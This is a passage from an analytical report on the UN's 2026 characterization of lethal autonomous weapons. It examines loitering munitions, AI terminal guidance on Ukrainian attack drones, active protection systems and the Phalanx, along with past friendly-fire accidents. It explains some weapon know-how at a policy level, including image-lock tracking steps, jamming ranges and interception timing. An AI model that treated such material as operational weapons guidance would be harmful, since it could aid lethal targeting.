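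The report is good evidence that Kargu-2s reached Libya in breach of the embargo, which was what the Panel had to investigate, but much weaker evidence of how they chose their targets. The Panel did not identify any strike in which a Kargu-2 selected a target by itself, or say that one had killed anybody. It mentioned heavy casualties among Haftar's troops, but ordinary armed drones and other weapons were attacking them too. The Panel also did not explain in that passage how it knew what the munitions were programmed to do.

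An attack without a data link could also have happened in several ways:

- The operator chose a lorry on the screen, and the drone followed its image after the link failed.
- The crew sent the drone to coordinates where they knew there was a vehicle.
- The drone searched for something that looked like a vehicle or a person, and attacked the first match.

Only the third would clearly fall within the 2026 characterization. The word "find" suggests that the Panel meant this one, but a single word in a report about arms smuggling is weak evidence. STM's chief executive denied it, saying that the drone cannot attack unless an operator presses a button. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and the company had advertised autonomous features. An autonomous attack in Libya is possible, but nobody has shown that it happened.

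### Brazil's objection to a choice that grows old

The Harpy is a clearer case because nobody picks the particular radar it attacks. Brazil raised a harder one on the morning of 31 August 2026. Its delegate described munitions that people direct at a specific target, but that may keep searching for it while the situation on the ground changes. If such a munition can loiter "for hours or even days", he argued, the problems are "effectively indistinguishable from those of autonomy". He was particularly concerned about munitions for use against people.

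Brazil therefore proposed adding "and the time and circumstances of the engagement" to the sentence that excludes a system when the people behind the attack have determined its specific target. Choosing the target would then no longer be enough to exclude a weapon from the category.

Switzerland supported the addition at once. Norway's delegate called it "a promising clarification" but wanted time to consider it. On the principle, Norway went further than Brazil, arguing that any system able to identify, select and engage targets automatically deserves consideration, even if an operator has determined the target. It cited a very long run time and a wide area of operation as reasons for concern. Norway would have preferred to cover all such systems and deal with their differences in the rules, but it accepted the exclusion as part of a compromise. Its delegate said this meant that "we will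 not cover all systems that are of concern".

That afternoon Ireland said duration matters because the operator's original assessment of the target degrades the longer a system operates and the further it travels, according to the United Nations transcript. Panama, Mexico, Peru and New Zealand also liked the idea, and Germany thought it might help but would need some adjustment.

Pakistan's "paradigm case" that morning was a munition sent against a category of objects over a wide area and for a long time. Such a munition is covered even without Brazil's addition, because nobody has chosen a specific target. The description also fits the Harpy fairly closely, so the kind of weapon that Pakistan regarded as the reason for the talks had been in service for decades before they began.

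This is awkward for China, which bought Harpys from Israel in the 1990s and argued the same morning that "emerging technologies" should not include weapons that have existed for a long time. As In den Bosch explained it, the characterization has no exemption for old weapons, although subparagraph (c) would allow states to agree on one later.

### One word with two purposes

Delegations objected that In den Bosch's phrase "moment of engagement" was too exact, so Britain proposed "circumstances" instead. Brazil agreed, saying that the operational circumstances had always mattered more to it than the precise time.

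Britain and Brazil wanted the word "circumstances" for nearly opposite reasons. Britain counted loitering munitions among the weapons whose exact moment of engagement nobody determines, and it preferred "circumstances" because the word would not cover "the sorts of munitions that we already see in use". Brazil wanted the word added so that it would cover some loitering munitions. If the Group had adopted it, the two governments would probably have disagreed about which weapons it covered.

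Türkiye, where STM makes the Kargu, said the "moment" condition would wrongly cover systems such as loitering munitions. Pakistan welcomed the condition because it would cover a munition that autonomously selects when to strike.

Bangladesh found a loophole in the exclusion. An army could set a broad period, such as any time before nightfall, and claim to have determined the moment of attack, although the munition would still select the exact time within that period. Bangladesh wanted the exclusion to require that a human both choose the target and decide to engage it.

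India asked what "circumstances of engagement" meant, where the term came from, and how anybody could determine them. The question is fair, since a commander cannot determine who will be walking past a target six hours later. South Korea and Singapore suggested referring to "anticipated" circumstances, which would at least make compliance possible, but a commander who anticipated them wrongly would still comply.

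### A radar chosen at six and struck at noon

Suppose a reconnaissance drone films a radar lorry in an orchard beside a road at six in the morning. The commander sees that nobody else is near the lorry and chooses it as the target. Its radar is off. She orders the launch of a munition that, like the Harpy, homes on radar signals. The munition circles until noon, when a radar of the right type switches on, and then dives at that radar.

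Over those six hours, the chance that the munition will attack the lorry she chose depends first on where it may search. If its search area is 20 kilometres on each side, the lorry may have left it, because crews of mobile radars move often to avoid attack. If the lorry has a one-in-five chance of leaving in any given hour, the probability that it is still there is 96 per cent after ten minutes but only 26 per cent after six hours. Another radar of the same type may also have arrived, and the munition cannot distinguish between the two.

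The commander could instead limit the search to within 300 metres of the orchard. If the lorry has gone, the munition will most likely find nothing and destroy itself. If a radar switches on there, it is very probably the one she chose.

The smaller box does not control who is near the lorry when the munition strikes. Suppose a passing vehicle spends one minute within the range at which the explosion would hurt its occupants. At six in the morning, when one vehicle passes every two hours, the chance that one is in range at a given moment is below 1 per cent. At noon, when one passes every five minutes on average, the chance is about 18 per cent. If fruit pickers start work in the orchard at eight, a munition that dives after that will almost certainly dive into a place with civilians in it.

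Brazil's argument combined two separate problems. In the large box, the munition may strike a radar that nobody chose. A strict reading of the exclusion can deal with that, since a commander who cannot reasonably expect the munition to find her lorry has not really determined the target. In the small box, the munition strikes the right lorry, but at a time when she would not have approved the attack. If the exclusion depends only on who chose the target, it still applies. Brazil's addition would have made a difference here, because nobody determined what the orchard would be like at noon.

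The same could happen with a weapon that nobody considers autonomous, such as a cruise missile that takes two hours to reach a bridge while the traffic on it changes. But the missile's crew knows roughly when it will arrive, and can plan the strike for three in the morning, when traffic is light. The commander in the example does not know when the strike will happen, because it depends on when the enemy switches on a radar. Pakistan's test, whether "the system itself determines when to strike", distinguishes the two cases better than flight time does.

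A video link would remove most of the difficulty. An operator looking at the orchard at noon would see the fruit pickers and could wait until they leave. That attack is outside the characterization with or without Brazil's wording, because a person decides to attack the lorry knowing what is around it. If jamming cuts the link at eleven and the munition is set to continue alone, the attack at noon again depends on what the commander saw at six.

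### What became of the proposal

The adopted characterization does not appear to include Brazil's idea. In den Bosch's statement of 4 September did not mention a second condition, which it probably would have if one had been adopted, because delegates had argued about it for a whole afternoon. Türkiye's reaction also suggests that the idea was left out. On the Monday, its delegate had opposed the change to a sentence that was "dear to our heart". On the Friday, she raised no objection to the exclusion and said her country was ready to join the consensus, according to the United Nations transcript of that meeting.

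India and Singapore had argued that time belongs in a later part of the report, among the limits on the duration and area of an operation. This is reasonable drafting, and a limit on hours is easier to apply than a rule about circumstances. But those limits are written for systems that fit the characterization. An army that excludes the noon attack from the characterization because its commander chose the lorry could say that the limit on duration does not apply to it either.

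Humanitarian law applies to the attack either way, so the commander still could not ignore the fruit pickers. She would have to take feasible precautions before the launch, such as finding out when people work in the orchard or setting the munition to stop searching at eight. But the general duty to take precautions does not specify how long the munition may search.

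## Attack drones that finish the strike alone

In the war in Ukraine, the pilot of a small attack drone usually watches the target on a screen until the drone is a few hundred metres away, when jamming or a hill cuts the radio link. Software can now steer the drone the rest of the way. This is a much smaller step towards autonomy than sending a munition to circle for hours in search of a target, which these small drones rarely do. But some of this software can also recognise vehicles, and a change of settings may be enough to let it choose a vehicle to attack.

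Many of these weapons are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot flies through a live video feed. Both armies began using them in late 2022 and found them indispensable by 2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that drones account for over 95 per cent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Fedorov was calling for an "Army of Robots" at the time, so he had reason to emphasise their role, but even a much lower figure would make the classification of these drones important.

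### From a mark on the screen to a hit

Jamming works best near the target. Suppose a drone is 10 kilometres from its pilot and 500 metres from a lorry carrying an equally powerful jammer. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, and the jammer is twenty times closer, so its signal at the drone is 400 times stronger than the pilot's. Hills and trees weaken the pilot's signal further as the drone descends. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who flew with a Ukrainian team for six months from late 2024, came home rather disillusioned and called FPV drones "highly susceptible" to jamming, according to the war newsletter Trench Art.

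Terminal guidance is software that takes over for the last stretch. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. The pilot finds an object in the video, puts a marker on it and presses a button.
2. The software stores that part of the picture as a template.
3. In each new frame, the software looks for the best match close to where it expects the object to be. It also updates the template, because the object grows and turns as the drone approaches. At 100 kilometres an hour and 30 frames a second, the drone flies almost a metre between frames.
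4. The software measures where the object is in the picture and how fast it is drifting, and steers to meet it, much as a homing missile does.
5. If the link fails, the software keeps making these corrections until the drone hits. The pilot can no longer call off the attack.

This is much like the way a Javelin missile follows the image patch its gunner has framed, without having to identify what is in it. The time involved is also similar, since a drone at that speed covers 400 metres in about 14 seconds.

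A pilot with the call sign Mex told Reuters that his unit attacked what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away and could not have hit it without the guidance (Pavlov and Hunder (2025), *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*). Russian forces also intercepted the video feed of a Ukrainian drone that locked on to a target and flew on after losing its signal, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage*. One video cannot show how often this succeeds, but it shows the technique in use outside a company's demonstration.

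### When the software finds the target

Recognising objects requires a neural network trained on pictures of vehicles. In each frame, the network draws a box around every object it recognises and gives the box a label and a confidence score. Who chooses the target depends on the step after this.

StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2026) describes Ukrainian drones whose software only identifies possible targets, after which an operator confirms which ones are real.

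The software may also correct the pilot's mark. Mex said his guidance system has a memory bank of motorcycles, cars and other objects. He seems to have meant that he can mark a car roughly from two or three kilometres away and the software will adjust to it. With only one car on the road, this just corrects an imprecise mark. But if two cars are ten metres apart, a camera with a 40-degree view and a picture 1,920 pixels wide would show them only 13 pixels apart from two kilometres away, and the software might settle on either one. That would be an error if the pilot meant the other car, but if he put the mark between them because either would do, the software selected the target.

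Finally, the software may pick a box itself after the link is lost, for example the one with the highest score. This is a small technical addition to a drone that can already recognise vehicles and steer into them.

Product names are a poor guide to which of these a drone does. TFL-1, a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, has a green mode for manual tracking, a red one for "AI targeting" and a blue one tuned for armoured vehicles, according to UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*. "AI targeting" could mean that the software chooses a target, or only that it is better at following one. The word "autonomous" is also ambiguous, because Ukrainian sources often use it to mean "unmanned", according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and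 International Studies, a Washington research institute. In December 2024, for example, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people steered the machines by remote control.

### How many drones, how far and how accurate

AI-guided drones were still rare in 2024. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year, according to CSIS, equal to about half of one per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it built. By November 2025, Ukraine had rolled out dozens of guidance systems and installed some of them in thousands of drones, Pavlov and Hunder reported. Trench Art dates their large-scale use on short-range quadcopters to 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones to 2026. One fixed-wing model, the Hornet, has a range of 150 kilometres, according to StrategyPage. There seems to be no public count of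 the strikes in 2026 that used such guidance.

Most figures for range come from manufacturers. The Fourth Law gives 400 to 500 metres for TFL-1. Lorenz Meier of Auterion, which sells a rival system, said its engagement range doubled from about 500 metres to a kilometre between spring and summer 2024, according to DroneXL (2024). CSIS reports a similar increase in the range for recognising targets, from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat and up to two in good conditions. Its study draws on dozens of interviews with officers, officials and manufacturers, so it is independent of any one company but not of the industry. The weakest evidence is in reports like that of UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian news site, which describes the abilities of the developer DoD Solution from the company's public materials and job descriptions.

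The hit rates should be read with the same care. An unnamed Ukrainian official gave Reuters some early figures in July 2024, and The Christian Science Monitor repeated them. A front-line unit later tested TFL-1. The French newspaper Le Monde reported the result, and the news agency RBC-Ukraine repeated it.

| Reported by | Pilot alone | With guidance | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Christian Science Monitor | 30–50%; as low as 10% for new pilots | About 80% | An official's statement; the figure with guidance was a forecast |
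| CSIS | 10–20% | 70–80% | Interviews |
| RBC-Ukraine | Not given | 10 hits in the first 10 launches | Trials with a front-line unit |

The figures for guided drones agree more closely than those for pilots alone, so it is unclear how much the software improves results. Going from 50 to 80 per cent is a useful gain, while going from 10 to 80 would transform the weapon. The agreement on 80 per cent is a little suspicious, because the official predicted that figure before the technology was in wide use. The forecast may have been good, or the people CSIS interviewed may have repeated a number already in circulation.

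CSIS also reports that Ukrainian units now need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. That fits the hit rates it reports, since a 12 per cent success rate means about eight attempts per hit and a 75 per cent rate means about 1.3. But both sets of numbers could have come from the same people, so one may not independently confirm the other. A hit also sometimes means landing within a "reasonable radius" of the target, not on a particular point.

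Soldiers took part in the TFL-1 trial, and they had less reason than the maker to exaggerate how well the product worked. But ten launches are very few, and a module that hits three times out of four would still score ten out of ten in about one such trial in eighteen. The result does make a true hit rate below one half very unlikely, provided that the targets were no easier than those in battle. People in the industry told Reuters that the software often still needs improvement. Terminal guidance clearly works and probably raises the hit rate a good deal, but nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison.

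### What is known about Russian drones

Pavlov and Hunder write that Russia has also deployed image-lock guidance, but they name no system and give no numbers. Russian videos of the Lancet, a loitering munition, appear to show its software locking on to vehicles as early as 2023. Russia also set up the Rubikon centre in 2024 to integrate drones into its forces, but the centre's existence is not evidence that those drones use any particular software.

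The most important Russian case is the V2U, which can select targets itself, according to Ukraine's military intelligence agency. The agency said the drone carries an Nvidia computer and navigates by comparing its camera picture with stored images of the ground. This hardware makes the claim about target selection plausible but does not prove it, because the same computer could run software that only follows a target marked by a pilot.

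On the Ukrainian side, CSIS found that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield" and that drones typically did not find, select and engage a target entirely by themselves. That finding is now rather old, and CSIS defined autonomy strictly, as the ability to reach goals in complex and unpredictable surroundings. A drone that flies into whichever vehicle gets the highest score would hardly count as autonomous by that definition, but it would still fit the Group's characterization, which requires only that it can identify, select and engage a target.

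### One drone in three settings

Suppose a pilot sends a drone with all three settings to a road behind the front where lorries are passing. The system consists of the drone, its guidance module and the pilot's equipment. On the most automatic setting, it can identify, select and engage a target without the pilot, and its charge can kill. The remaining question is whether the pilot determined the specific target in this attack.

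An operator who marks a lorry has selected the target, even if the link to the drone fails a second later. France told the Group on 31 August 2026 that the text does not cover a system "if a human targets instead of the system", according to the United Nations transcript. Italy likewise understood the exclusion to limit the text to cases where operators do not intervene in defining the object.

The answer is less certain if the pilot accepts a box that the software has drawn. Paragraph 25 does not specify how carefully a person must look before he has "determined" a target. With the camera described earlier, a seven-metre lorry is 18 pixels long from one kilometre and 46 from 400 metres, so the pilot may be able to see that it is a lorry but not whose it is. His picture may also be worse than the software's, because his comes over a radio link full of interference and the software's comes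 straight from the camera. At one kilometre he has at most 36 seconds to look before impact, and less if jamming starts sooner.

A sensible reading is that the pilot determined the target if he had enough time and a clear enough picture to refuse it. An army could reverse the arrangement, so that the drone attacks the boxed target unless the pilot objects. That attack should count as covered, because the software has selected the target and the pilot has only a veto, which he loses if the link fails.

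If the pilot tells the drone to attack any vehicle on a stretch of road, the characterization covers the attack because he has supplied a category and an area, like the pilot who sends a Brimstone missile to search a box for tanks. It does not cover the attack if the vehicles are a group he has just seen himself, as with the four tanks in the farmyard.

| Setting | If the drone has only this setting | If the drone has all three |
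|---|---|---|
| Pilot marks the object | Outside, because the drone cannot select a target | Outside, because the pilot determined the target |
| Pilot accepts a proposal | Outside, if acceptance is a real choice | Outside, if acceptance is a real choice |
| Drone chooses any vehicle in an area | Covered | Covered |

### What a change of setting does

The two columns give the same result for every attack, but the proof an army needs depends on the drone. If the drone can only follow a mark, its design is enough to show that a person chose the target. The army needs other evidence of that for a drone with all three settings, as it might with a Harop.

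That is difficult, because the drone destroys itself and the pilot's recording ends when the link does. But the pilot marks the target before the link is lost, so the pilot's equipment could save the picture, the time and the marker's position for every strike. An army that kept such records could easily prove most of its exclusions. The records would be less useful if the software can change targets after the link is lost. Outsiders would struggle to check this because, according to CSIS, Ukrainian developers encrypt their software to stop Russia copying it.

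A drone can also switch from pursuing the pilot's target to selecting its own in the middle of an attack. Suppose the pilot marks a lorry driving at 50 kilometres an hour, the link fails, and the lorry disappears behind trees for three seconds. At that speed, it can have moved at most 42 metres. If the software looks for a similar lorry within that distance, it is still searching for the pilot's target. If it accepts any vehicle in view, the pilot's choice no longer determines what the drone hits. A single number in a settings file may control which of these the software does, and the pilot may not know what that number is.

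Because the characterization depends on what a system can do, any rules on testing or legal review should cover an army's whole stock of these drones, even if it orders its pilots always to mark targets by hand. The burden is limited because the army can avoid it by buying drones without the most automatic setting, and it has good reason to test that setting if it wants to keep it.

Enforcing this at the front would be harder. Guidance software comes in small modules that fit many kinds of drone, and the unit that tried TFL-1 ordered the first batch itself. A drone could therefore leave the factory outside the category and enter it when soldiers fit a module in a workshop, probably with no lawyer present. States would have to treat the drone and its module as one system and ask the questions again at that point. They would not need to do so after every update, only after those that change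 who selects the target, such as one that lets the software choose after the link fails. Retraining the software to ignore a new decoy does not change that, though it may call for fresh tests.

### Ukraine's appeal to the realities of war

On 31 August, Ukraine's delegate called the rolling text a solid basis and did not ask the Group to change the characterization. He supported the principle that responsibility for complying with humanitarian law cannot pass to machines, but described human judgment and control as "not absolute", since their purpose is compliance. He said the wording had to protect victims of war and take into account "the realities of armed conflict", including realistic scenarios for using these weapons, or states would not accept the instrument.

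This is hard to dispute as a point about law-making, because soldiers will ignore a rule they cannot follow under jamming. It is less clear what Ukraine needs the flexibility for. The government says a human must make any decision to strike, and if its pilots choose each target, their attacks already fall outside the characterization. The appeal would matter more if Ukraine wanted drones to choose targets after losing the link. CSIS found that Ukraine's armed forces want as much autonomy as possible, but with people still making the engagement decisions.

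Türkiye objected to extending a control requirement beyond the time when a system is active in an operation, because systems may need limited autonomy to complete a mission or defend themselves when communications fail. On 4 September it put on record its understanding that the agreed text does not rule out autonomous functions within "mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", according to the United Nations transcript. Those parameters could be one marked lorry, a case the exclusion already covers, but they could also be any vehicle on a road, in which case the system selects the target.

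An exception for jammed links would also be very broad, because jamming is now normal near the front. Armies have more than one way to deal with it. For many strikes there, Ukrainian units use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which gives an enemy no signal to jam and lets the pilot watch and steer until impact. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that these make up 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The cable adds weight, can snag or break, and would not suit a drone that flies 150 kilometres.

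## Active protection systems and close-in weapon systems

A tank crew has about half a second to react to a rocket fired from across the street. Armies therefore fit some vehicles with active protection systems, which use sensors and launchers to detect and intercept incoming rockets, missiles or drones. Ships and bases have a larger equivalent, the close-in weapon system, which is a short-range automatic gun or missile launcher. Once a crew switches them on, both kinds of system select their own targets, so they seem to fit the opening sentence of the characterization. But hardly any government in the talks wants to give these weapons up, and some would prefer a description that excludes them.

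### A rocket fired from 100 metres

The Israeli company Rafael makes Trophy, probably the best-known active protection system. Israel began installing it on its Merkava tanks in late 2010, according to Feickert (2016), in *Army and Marine Corps Active Protection System (APS) Efforts*, a report for the US Congress. The US Army has since put it on some of its Abrams tanks. It works in five steps:

1. Four flat radar antennas around the turret watch every direction and detect a small object approaching fast.
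2. The radar measures the object's position again and again, and the computer works out its speed and path. It also checks that the object moves like a rocket or missile.
3. The computer extends the path to see whether it passes through a zone around the tank. If the rocket is going to miss, Trophy holds its fire.
4. If the rocket is going to hit, a launcher on that side of the turret swings round and fires a tight burst of metal slugs, which break up the warhead a few metres from the tank.
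5. The computer shows the crew where the rocket came from, and they decide whether to shoot back.

The third step needs precise measurement. At 100 metres, a one-degree change in the rocket's direction moves the point of impact by 1.75 metres, nearly half the width of a tank.

Suppose the rocket averages 200 metres a second, which is roughly right for a common shoulder-fired type over 100 metres, and the slugs have to meet it 10 metres from the tank. The rocket covers the first 90 metres in 0.45 seconds. Feickert cites a Congressional Budget Office calculation for a system that needs 0.3 seconds to react, which would leave 0.15 seconds to spare. A person needs about 0.25 seconds to press a button when a light comes on, without thinking about what the light means.

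| Who has to act | Time needed | Shortest distance at which the tank is safe |
|---|---|---|
| The system alone | 0.3 seconds | 70 metres |
| The system, after a person presses a button by reflex | 0.55 seconds | 120 metres |
| The system, after a person looks for two seconds | 2.3 seconds | 470 metres |

The first distance matches the budget office's finding that such a system could stop a rocket only if the attacker fired from at least 30 to 100 metres away. The last distance is further than most soldiers would try to hit a tank with this kind of rocket. Requiring a person to approve each interception would therefore leave the tank unprotected against most of the rockets it is likely to face.

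The argument that crews have no time to approve a shot is weaker for slower or more distant threats. A guided missile fired from four kilometres away may fly for some twenty seconds, though the radar might detect it only near the end. A small drone approaching at 100 kilometres an hour takes more than three seconds to cover the same 90 metres, so a crew member who was already watching could just about approve the shot. Manufacturers now also offer these systems as a defence against drones, where automatic fire is less necessary than it is against rockets.

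Other designs differ mainly in how they stop the rocket. Iron Fist, also Israeli, launches a small interceptor that explodes beside the rocket and stops it mostly by blast. Some systems use only "soft-kill" measures, which jam a missile's guidance or hide the vehicle in smoke, rather than "hard-kill" measures, which physically strike the incoming weapon.

### The Phalanx gun and its operator

The American Phalanx, which has defended warships since 1980, is a six-barrelled 20-millimetre gun that fires 75 rounds a second. One of its built-in radars searches for targets, and another tracks both the target and the bullets so that the computer can adjust the aim until they meet. The computer checks whether an object is approaching, whether its speed is within set limits and whether it could hit the ship. It does not check for the radio signal that identifies friendly aircraft.

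The Phalanx gun is effective to about 1.5 kilometres. If its radar detects a missile five kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second, the missile comes within range about twelve seconds later and would hit the ship five seconds after that. A supersonic missile flying at 850 metres a second would come within range in about four seconds and hit the ship less than two seconds later. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely reportedly used its Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile that had come within about a mile.

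The operator's part depends on the mode:

| Mode | What the gun does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic air defence | Finds, assesses, tracks and fires at a target, then looks for the next | Watches, and can order it to hold fire |
| Manual air defence | Finds, assesses and tracks a target, then recommends firing | Gives the order to fire |
| Surface mode, on newer versions | Tracks what the operator has picked | Picks a boat or slow aircraft on a thermal camera and fires |

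In automatic mode the operator can stop the gun, but this gives them only limited control. If they take one second to notice a mistake and react, the gun has already fired 75 rounds. The crew has much more influence beforehand, when they choose the mode, the speed limits and the directions in which the gun may not fire.

### The ordered test

The first question in the test is what the system consists of. For a single tank, it is the radar, computer and launchers. The boundary is less clear if several tanks share radar data, so that one detects a rocket and another fires at it. Feickert noted that engineers had not yet worked out how neighbouring vehicles would divide the defence. Aurel Sari, a law professor, warned on EJIL: Talk! that the adopted phrase "operating together" allows the combination to change with the circumstances, so it may not be possible to define it in advance. He added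 that a sensor that only *may* feed into an autonomous attack might then need a legal review as part of a weapon. One possible example is a scout car whose radar warns the tanks behind it.

Trophy, and Phalanx in automatic mode, identify an object as a threat, select it and fire at it without operator intervention. Phalanx still has this capability in manual mode, because its crew can switch it to automatic.

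The fourth question, whether the people behind the attack determined the specific target, is nearly as easy to answer. When a crew switches Trophy on, the rocket that Trophy later hits may still be in storage. The crew has decided only that Trophy should stop anything of a certain kind that is about to hit the tank. That class is much narrower than "any tank in this valley", but the system still picks targets from it, and under the Chair's statement of 4 September, choosing a class does not take a weapon outside the characterization. A Phalanx operator who approves one particular target takes that engagement outside it, if there is time for the approval to be a real choice.

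The third question, about lethality, remains. A government that wants these systems excluded would probably start with lethality, or argue that they target only munitions or that their purpose is defensive.

### Whether a rocket is a target

Shooting down a rocket can count as engaging a target, because paragraph 25 refers simply to "a target" and soldiers routinely use that word for missiles and shells. Under subparagraph (b), a system stays in the category even when a particular use of it only damages objects, such as a rocket in flight.

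A more legal version of the argument is that an interception is not an attack. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in ...". A defensive act can therefore be an attack, but lawyers can still disagree about whether destroying a munition in mid-air is violence against the adversary. The disagreement hardly matters for the classification, because the opening sentence of paragraph 25 does not mention attacks. The word appears in the exclusion in (a), for people who planned, decided upon or carried out "the attack". A state that denies there was an attack would find it harder to use that exclusion.

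### Whether they can cause loss of life

The lethality condition is more promising for such a government because the final wording is stricter than "lethal force", the phrase in the Chair's compromise of 31 August. According to EJIL: Talk!, the adopted sentence requires a system to be capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". This wording is closer to what Russia had asked for, and the third question in the test has to use it.

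These words still describe a capability, as In den Bosch said on the record, so a system can qualify without having killed anyone. Under (b), Phalanx remains in the category even when it destroys a missile and nobody is hurt, provided that it could have engaged a target with fatal results.

Phalanx clearly could. Its radar can track an aircraft with people inside as well as a missile, and its bullets would kill them.

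Trophy is harder to classify because its normal targets have no crew, so it can kill only people who happen to be near the interception. The phrase "in a way that results in loss of life" does not specify whose life. On a broad reading, Trophy meets the condition because it can kill a soldier walking beside the tank. On a narrow reading, it does not, because the engagement must be able to kill people who are the target or are inside it. Subparagraph (b) does not settle which reading is correct, because it deals with the outcome of a particular use and does not supply a capability the system lacks.

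The broad reading seems better because it adds no words to the sentence and because the Chair stressed what a system can do. Its disadvantage is that nearly every explosive device can kill someone who is close enough. China's concern about devices that kill only in extreme circumstances carries more weight here than it did for flares, because an active protection system does identify and select targets.

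Under the broad reading, small technical differences also determine whether a system counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. A jammer does not count, and neither does a smoke launcher unless its canisters can kill. The French Galix, which Feickert describes, could automatically fire smoke rounds, decoys or anti-personnel rounds from the same launchers, so its classification could depend on what the crew had loaded. An army could also connect Trophy's radar to the tank's machine gun and let the gun fire automatically at the place the rocket came from. That system would target the person who fired the rocket and would be a lethal autonomous weapon on either reading. It would need little equipment that a modern tank does not already carry.

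The US directive avoids this problem because it applies to both lethal and non-lethal force, as the annotated text from CNAS (2023), a Washington research institute, shows. The directive can therefore treat Trophy as autonomous regardless of whom it might kill, and exempt it from senior review as a local defence.

### Whether a defensive purpose matters

Under the Chair's statement, classification does not depend on a weapon's purpose, so Trophy's classification does not change because it exists to save lives. Similarly, a Phalanx has the same capability whether it protects a hospital ship or a warship on its way to bombard a port.

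Türkiye's statement of 4 September suggests that its government thought the characterization could cover self-defence systems. Türkiye understood paragraph 36(d) to allow some autonomous functions, including those "for self-protection and navigation", according to the United Nations transcript. It would have had less need to say so if the characterization excluded self-defence systems altogether. But the delegate may have been thinking of a large drone that has a self-defence function and would count as autonomous for other reasons.

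Age is another possible excuse for excluding these systems. The Soviet Union developed Drozd, the first active protection system to enter service, between 1977 and 1982. Paragraph 25 covers old weapons as well as new ones, but a state could still point to the words "emerging technologies" in the Group's title and claim that old guns were never part of the discussion.

The adopted text almost certainly covers a Phalanx in automatic mode. It probably also covers a hard-kill active protection system, but that depends on whether a bystander's death meets the text's wording on loss of life, a question the Chair did not address. It almost certainly does not cover soft-kill systems.

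### Norway's case for covering them anyway

Norway saw no harm in covering such weapons. Its delegate told the Group on the morning of 31 August that close-in weapon systems and certain fire-and-forget munitions "simply do not raise particular concerns" about human judgment and control, according to the United Nations transcript (2026). If a weapon in the category is easy to control, the later rules will require little that its owner does not already do.

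The delegate acknowledged that some governments wanted to avoid covering existing systems that have "largely not been controversial", and seems to have thought that the exclusion in (a) would help to keep close-in weapon systems out. The exclusion does so only when an operator approves the target, because in automatic mode nobody has chosen the particular missile. Some delegations may therefore have accepted paragraph 25 believing that it left out close-in weapon systems, when its wording covers them in automatic mode.

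The governments on the other side have reasonable concerns. India warned that too broad a description would distract from the main systems the Group wants to regulate. The African states did not want the rules to constrain technology that countries need for legitimate defence. A navy that has used Phalanx for forty years may see little point in new paperwork, and it may suspect that calling the gun a lethal autonomous weapon is the first step towards restricting it. Covering such systems would also make agreement harder, because states that have many of them would have more to lose from binding rules, and any one of those states can refuse under the consensus rule.

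Norway would presumably answer the last point by saying that the rules can contain an exemption. Italy suggested something similar, asking the Group to leave the possible exclusion of specific weapons to the negotiations that follow. States can attach conditions to an exemption, which they can't do if the definition simply leaves a system out. The American exemption for local defence, for example, does not cover weapons that fire at people.

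Both sides in this argument assumed that such weapons have caused little trouble. That is only partly true.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-known failures involved Patriot, an American air-defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. Patriot is usually based on land and has a much longer range than Phalanx, but its crew also has little time to check how the software has classified an object on the radar screen.

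On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile because its flight path fitted the profile. A British board of inquiry found that this profile was too broad for the actual threat and that the aircraft's identification signal was probably not working. The battery also lacked full contact with the wider air-defence network. Its crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

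A day later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired a missile at the radar and damaged it without hurting anyone. On 2 April, another battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Scharre's *Army of None*, the officer in charge had only ordered the launchers made ready, but they were set to fire automatically and did so.

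Patriots also intercepted nine Iraqi missiles in that campaign, so about two in eleven of their successful engagements hit a friendly aircraft. Eleven engagements are far too few to estimate a reliable error rate, but the result is clearly controversial.

Paragraph 25 also treats the two shootdowns differently. Nobody decided to fire at the F/A-18, so the characterization covers that engagement. In the Tornado case, a crew approved one particular object on the screen. If that approval was a real choice, the crew determined the specific target, and the engagement falls outside the characterization even though they misidentified it. The same wrong label could have killed the same two people in either mode, so excluding manual engagements from the category does not show that they are safe.

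### Accidents with close-in guns

Phalanx has its own list of accidents:

- In 1983, the frigate USS Antrim shot a target drone at close range during an exercise. Debris bounced off the sea and hit the ship, starting a fire that killed a civilian instructor.
- In 1989, the gun on USS El Paso hit a target drone, then fired again as the wreck fell towards the sea. Some of the bullets struck USS Iwo Jima and killed an officer.
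- In 1991, during the Gulf War, the gun on USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship USS Missouri had released to confuse an Iraqi missile. Four rounds hit the Missouri.
- In 1996, the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American A-6 that was towing a target for it. Both crew members ejected and survived. An inquiry found that an officer had given the order to fire too early.

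Automatic target selection caused only some of these accidents. The Antrim's gun hit its intended target, and the Yūgiri accident began with a human order. The El Paso and the Jarrett are better examples of a gun selecting a target that its crew would have rejected. In both cases, the object met the gun's criteria, and another ship was in the line of fire.

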